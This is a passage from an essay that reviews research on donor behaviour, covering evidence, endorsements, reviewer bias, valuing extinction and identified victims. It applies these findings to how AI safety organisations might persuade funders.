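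U = c + β·A(γg) + (1 − β)·e·W(g)

Here β is how much the donor cares about results, from 0 to 1, and γ is how effective the donor thinks the charity is. A is the value the donor places on the good the gift does. W is the warm glow, which the donor gets in full once the gift reaches some minimum size, and e is the donor's emotional connection to the charity. Scientific evidence raises γ but may lower e by interrupting the story. A donor with a β close to 1 then gives more, while one with a β close to 0 may give nothing.

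The model also predicts that altruists give larger amounts to fewer charities, so Karlan and Wood use the size of past gifts as a sign of motive. This sign is rough because people who give more may also be richer or read their post more carefully. The scientific version of the 2007 letter also left out the hug, so small donors may have been put off more by the loss of the happy ending than by the science.

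An AI safety group can't offer the same kind of evidence, because nobody can run a trial that compares extinction rates. It could show that its method catches more of the dangerous behaviour in existing AI systems, but the donor would still need a reason to think this makes a catastrophe less likely. The donors who responded to evidence in this experiment were giving around $100 by post, so they are a poor guide to how someone considering a $10 million gift would respond.

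### The name of another funder

A funder who can't judge a charity directly can look at who else supports it. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2020) tested this with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms. TechnoServe wrote to 61,466 Americans who had never given to it and promised that another donor would add two dollars for every dollar they gave. Half the letters named the donor as the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, and half left it anonymous.

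Naming the Gates Foundation raised the share of people who gave from 0.84 percent to 1.06 percent and the average revenue per letter from $0.31 to $0.44. The effect was about five times as large among people who had given to poverty charities that the foundation supports, perhaps because they knew more about its work.

Karlan and List think the foundation's name worked mainly as a sign of quality, since donors could assume that the foundation had checked TechnoServe carefully. In a separate survey, telling people about the foundation's support raised the share who rated TechnoServe as high quality from 27 to 35 percent, but the result was not statistically significant on the full five-point scale. Karlan and List don't rule out that people also noticed a famous name or wanted to copy a celebrity.

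If their explanation is right, the foundation acted as a messenger, telling donors through its grant that the charity was good. Suppose a donor thinks a charity is equally likely to be good or bad. If a careful foundation funds 20 percent of the good charities it considers and 5 percent of the bad ones, its grant should raise the donor's confidence that the charity is good from 50 to 80 percent. If a less careful foundation funds 20 percent of the good ones and 15 percent of the bad ones, its grant should raise that confidence only to 57 percent.

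This kind of endorsement is less useful for a warning about AI. When a foundation known for its concern about AI funds a safety group, other funders learn that the group is probably competent, but little about whether AI could cause extinction, because the foundation already believed it could. They would learn more about the danger from a grant by a foundation with no history of worrying about AI, for the same reason that a warning from a company's former lawyer is stronger evidence than one from a campaigner.

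A well-known donor can also discourage other funders, who may decide that the project no longer needs their money. Economists call this crowding out. Crowding out didn't outweigh the benefits for TechnoServe, whose match depended on other people giving. But a foundation that learns a billionaire already pays for most of a group's work may reasonably ask what its own grant would add.

### How experts score unusual proposals

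Many funders rely on reviewers, who may be wary of unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this in a real grant competition for medical research at an American university. They had 142 researchers score 15 proposals each, chosen at random from 150. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

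Boudreau and colleagues judged a proposal's novelty by whether it combined subject keywords that earlier medical research had not. Scores rose slightly with novelty at the low end of the range, but the most novel proposals received lower scores. An applicant might therefore do better to present a project on AI control as an extension of familiar work on software security than as the start of a new science.

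The evidence for a novelty penalty is weaker than it first appears, because nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing it in other ways. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for differences in topic, the applicant's publications, and features such as the number of figures. Without these adjustments, the estimated penalty was about a tenth as large and could have been due to chance. They also acknowledge that highly novel projects may be less likely to succeed.

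Boudreau and colleagues have stronger evidence about expertise, because they assigned reviewers at random. Reviewers who worked on the disease being studied scored proposals 0.37 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who didn't. Between the least and most expert reviewers, the gap was about one point. They suggest that experts are harsher because they notice more problems. A machine-learning researcher might find more faults in an AI safety proposal than a generalist would, even if both take the danger equally seriously.

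Reviewers also seem to respond to an applicant's choice of words, but not in the same way at every funder. *Gender Differences in Scientific Communication and Their Impact on Grant Funding Decisions* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2020) compared applications that the same pool of American researchers had sent to the Gates Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of medical research. Men and women consistently wrote differently, but the effect of those differences on funding varied greatly between the two.

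*Is Blinded Review Enough?*, a study of almost 7,000 proposals to the Gates Foundation, found that women received lower scores even though reviewers didn't know the applicants' names. Differences in wording largely explained the gap. Reviewers preferred broad words, which appear in proposals on many topics, to narrow words, which appear in proposals on only a few, and women used more narrow words. However, using broad words didn't predict better research afterwards.

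An AI safety applicant could take this as a reason to write "tools for finding out what an AI system is planning" instead of "mechanistic interpretability". That is probably good advice when applying to a foundation with generalist reviewers. But neither study of wording was an experiment, and specialists at a public agency might prefer the technical term.

### Putting a price on extinction

Extinction would be such a large harm that even a tiny reduction in its probability can look cost-effective. If a funder can save one life for every $5,000 it spends on preventing malaria, a $1 million grant would save 200 lives. With a world population of eight billion, the same grant for AI safety would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 40 million.

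| How much the $1 million grant lowers the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $125 |
| 1 in 40 million | 200 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $125,000 |

Nobody can measure which row is right, and two careful people could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. One might then judge the grant to be among the best in the world and the other a waste of money. A funder may also suspect that any project could pass such a test if its backers claim a large enough harm. Officials who respond weakly to the size of a programme's impact might pay little attention to the calculation, but even a funder who takes it seriously has good reason to distrust it.

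People also seem to judge a project by the proportion of a problem it solves. Karlan and Wood describe an experiment in which people became less willing to pay for clean water that would save 4,500 refugees from cholera as the camp's population grew, even though the number of lives saved stayed the same. An AI safety project that removes one millionth of a danger may seem pointless for the same reason. It might help to describe the project as solving a large part of a smaller problem, such as detecting when a system is deceiving its operators.

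Some funders may also count people who haven't been born. If extinction would prevent the lives of a thousand times as many people as it would kill, the grant would need to lower the risk by only one in 40 billion to match the malaria programme.

*Psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, 2018) describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, because they would focus on the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, mainly because extinction would also mean the loss of humanity's future.

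*The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess on 2,507 people from the British and American public and a group of British students. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but most didn't find it uniquely bad, meaning they didn't see a bigger gap between near-extinction and extinction than between no catastrophe and near-extinction.

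More people found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species, or when humanity died out with less direct harm, for example because everyone became infertile. Reminding people of the long-term consequences had a similar effect. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, but participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it would mean losing a utopian future.

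Although these were moral judgments about imaginary disasters rather than decisions about money, they suggest how two funders who agree on every fact about AI could disagree about a grant. A funder who mainly counts immediate deaths would see a pandemic that kills most of humanity as nearly as bad as extinction, and could easily prefer to fund pandemic preparation. An applicant could remind this funder that extinction also eliminates future generations, but that would work only if the funder expected the future to be good and felt some duty to people who don't yet exist. Many funders could more easily accept an argument based on the eight billion people alive today.

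### One victim or everyone

A warning of extinction concerns eight billion possible victims but identifies none of them individually. Charities have long believed that people give more to help one identified person than to help a large number described in statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) mention Baby Jessica in *Sympathy and callousness*, a child who received more than $700,000 in donations after falling into a well in Texas in 1987.

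In their first experiment, the researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about one hungry girl and saw her picture, while others read statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

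| Appeal | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| One girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people treat the two appeals alike, but only because they gave less to the girl. This would discourage anyone who hopes that careful thought makes donors more generous towards large numbers of strangers. A foundation that trains its staff to ignore emotional stories might make them less responsive to stories without making them more responsive to statistics.

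Larger, more recent studies cast doubt on the whole effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Maier and colleagues repeated the research in 2024 and found an effect of zero. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) tested 2,003 participants and also failed to reproduce the result of a related experiment. The original experiment had only about 30 people in each group, and those who read about the girl didn't report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics.

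Tabi Ward led an experiment in which stories about individual victims made readers more concerned about AI, but it did not measure donations. An AI safety group has little reason to build its fundraising around a single victim, especially when applying to a foundation whose staff are paid to compare projects.

### What AI safety funders say they want

When funders describe their criteria, they tell applicants what they want to reward, but these descriptions don't show which part of a proposal changed anyone's mind.

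Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), for years the largest funder of AI safety work, has long said that it chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness (how little other funders spend on them) and tractability (how much difference more money would make). In a 2016 essay, *Hits-based Giving*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that the organization was open to supporting work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible benefits were large enough. He also argued against requiring strong evidence or expert agreement for every grant, because this would rule out many of the best opportunities.

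A proposal written for such a funder might admit that the project will probably fail, then estimate how much good it would do if it succeeded. Many other funders would find this odd, and a reviewer at a public agency could take the admission as a reason to reject the proposal.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, several advisers each estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation. The fund says its process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that all of them quite like. This should help highly novel proposals if they divide reviewers, because averaging the scores would hide one reviewer's enthusiasm.

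Both organisations were worried about AI before most of their applicants approached them. Their criteria therefore help explain how a group can win money from a funder who believes the warning, but not how to convince one who doesn't.

Foundations outside this circle rarely explain why they turn a proposal down, though some fund other work on AI. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme covering democracy, education, work, culture and security. These priorities are closer to everyday harms than to extinction, but the foundations may still believe the extinction warning. They may think that other donors already fund work on extinction risk, or that it falls outside their mission.

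A foundation that doubts the danger needs better evidence, while one that thinks the field has enough money needs to see a specific project that nobody is funding. If extinction falls outside a foundation's mission, the applicant could propose work, such as testing whether AI systems can help people carry out cyberattacks, that also reduces a harm the foundation already cares about.
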